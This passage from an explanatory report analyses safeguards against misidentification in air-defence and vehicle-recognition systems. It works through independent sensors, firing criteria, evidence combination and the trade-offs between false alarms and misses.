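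How many of the remaining errors a third check would catch depends on what it can detect. Suppose the check, used alone, misses 10% of the hostile vehicles, as the software and the supervisor each do. It could be another person viewing the same image, who misses 80% of the atypical vehicles, or a radar that detects metal through a tarpaulin and misses 10% of typical and atypical vehicles alike.

| Third check | Atypical vehicles all three miss | Typical vehicles all three miss |
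|---|---|---|
| Another person with the same image | 100 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51 | Almost none |
| Radar that detects covered metal | 100 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 6 | Almost none |

The other reviewer catches 13 of the 64 vehicles and the radar catches about 58, though both have the same overall miss rate. The tarpaulin hides the distinguishing cue from every reviewer of the image. The radar measures a property that the tarpaulin does not change, so its errors fall on different vehicles. A reviewer with a very different idea of what an armed pickup looks like would do better than the one in the table, but still could not see the cue under the tarpaulin.

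A second sensor is useful only if it measures something relevant that the first does not. Another radar would also have shown the Tornado descending towards the battery, whereas a reliable IFF reply would have supplied new evidence. Sensors can also fail together, as IFF and Link 16 did on Gettysburg. If software combines results from several sensors into one label, the operator may never learn that the sensors disagreed.

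Extra checks increase false alarms when one "hostile" result is enough to trigger a response. Adding a radar that wrongly flagged 5% of harmless vehicles could cause as many as 50 more false alarms per 1,000 harmless vehicles. Extra checks also take time, perhaps seconds to turn a camera towards an aircraft and usually minutes to send another aircraft to look.

### Stricter criteria for firing

After the Tornado's loss, the British Board favoured tighter criteria for labelling an object hostile. Specialists set these criteria beforehand, so they take none of the crew's time during an attack. But somebody has to update them when the enemy acquires a new weapon, or the software may miss it.

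Commanders can also require a second piece of evidence before a crew fires. Suppose one in 50 tracks approaching a battery is a missile, and the software is 100 times as likely to show a missile symbol for a missile as for a friendly aircraft. The symbol then raises the chance that the track is a missile from 2% to 67%. A second, independent piece of evidence that is ten times as likely for a missile as for a friendly aircraft raises it to 95%.

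If the second sign is that the track is flying straight at the battery, and the software has already taken this into account, the chance stays at 67%. The crew would count two reasons to fire without having any more evidence than before. A rule that requires two pieces of evidence therefore has to specify which sources count as separate.

Such a rule increases misses when the second source fails. If that source fails to confirm one in ten real missiles, a crew that always follows the rule will let those missiles through. Crews defending themselves may need an exception. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado would probably have used it, because they believed they were under attack and had about a minute to decide.

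The Navy display may offer a partial solution. Its guide to planned responses shows the earliest and latest points at which each action would be effective, so a crew could use the time between them to look for more evidence. A delay might have saved the Tornado, but a crew that waits until the last moment may have no time for a second shot if the first misses.

The evidence a crew needs should also depend on the action. Sounding a siren should require less evidence than shooting, as the Israeli air force's commander concluded after the drone strike near Yavne. A crew could also move a ship or ready a defensive weapon while it checks an identity, provided that readying the weapon does not also fire it. The Patriot battery that hit the Navy jet seems to have fired when its crew readied it.

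### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | Error it mainly reduces | Error or risk it may add | Time and workload | Evidence on atypical targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence display | False alarms on ambiguous tracks, possibly misses | Trust in a rating that copies the operator's own judgment | Time to read the list, but less talking | Morrison and colleagues used ambiguous tracks but reported no separate error rate |
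| "Unknown" output | Wrong labels on unlisted objects | Delay, or a guess by the crew | Perhaps 12 seconds per rejected object | Novak and colleagues tested two unlisted vehicles, without an operator |
| Better confidence estimates | Misplaced trust in doubtful labels | Misplaced trust in confident errors | Little extra work unless scores trigger checks | Schulze and colleagues have baseline results only |
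| Referral by workload | Both errors, where the software is unsure | Confident errors that nobody reviews | 9 to 15 seconds per case | Kaza and colleagues reported no separate result |
| Person judges first | Both errors, where a wrong label would mislead | Unfinished work under pressure | A full look at every object | Calculation |
| Different sensor | Misses, if either source can raise an alarm | More false alarms under the same rule | Seconds to minutes | Calculation |
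| Stricter firing criteria | False alarms | Misses of unfamiliar or unconfirmed threats | None for tighter criteria, up to minutes for a second source | The Tornado inquiry |

Safeguards against false alarms can together cause many misses. Suppose the software labels 20% of real attackers "unknown" and the crew may not fire on those. If the crew also needs a second sensor to confirm the rest, and it fails to confirm 10% of them, the crew will hold fire on 28% of the attackers, even though each rule seemed reasonable alone. The same crew might accept those rules for an aircraft that could be an airliner but reject them for a small drone approaching a barracks. Designers need to test the whole sequence, from the first label to the decision to fire, with disguised attackers and unusual friendly aircraft in the same scenarios.
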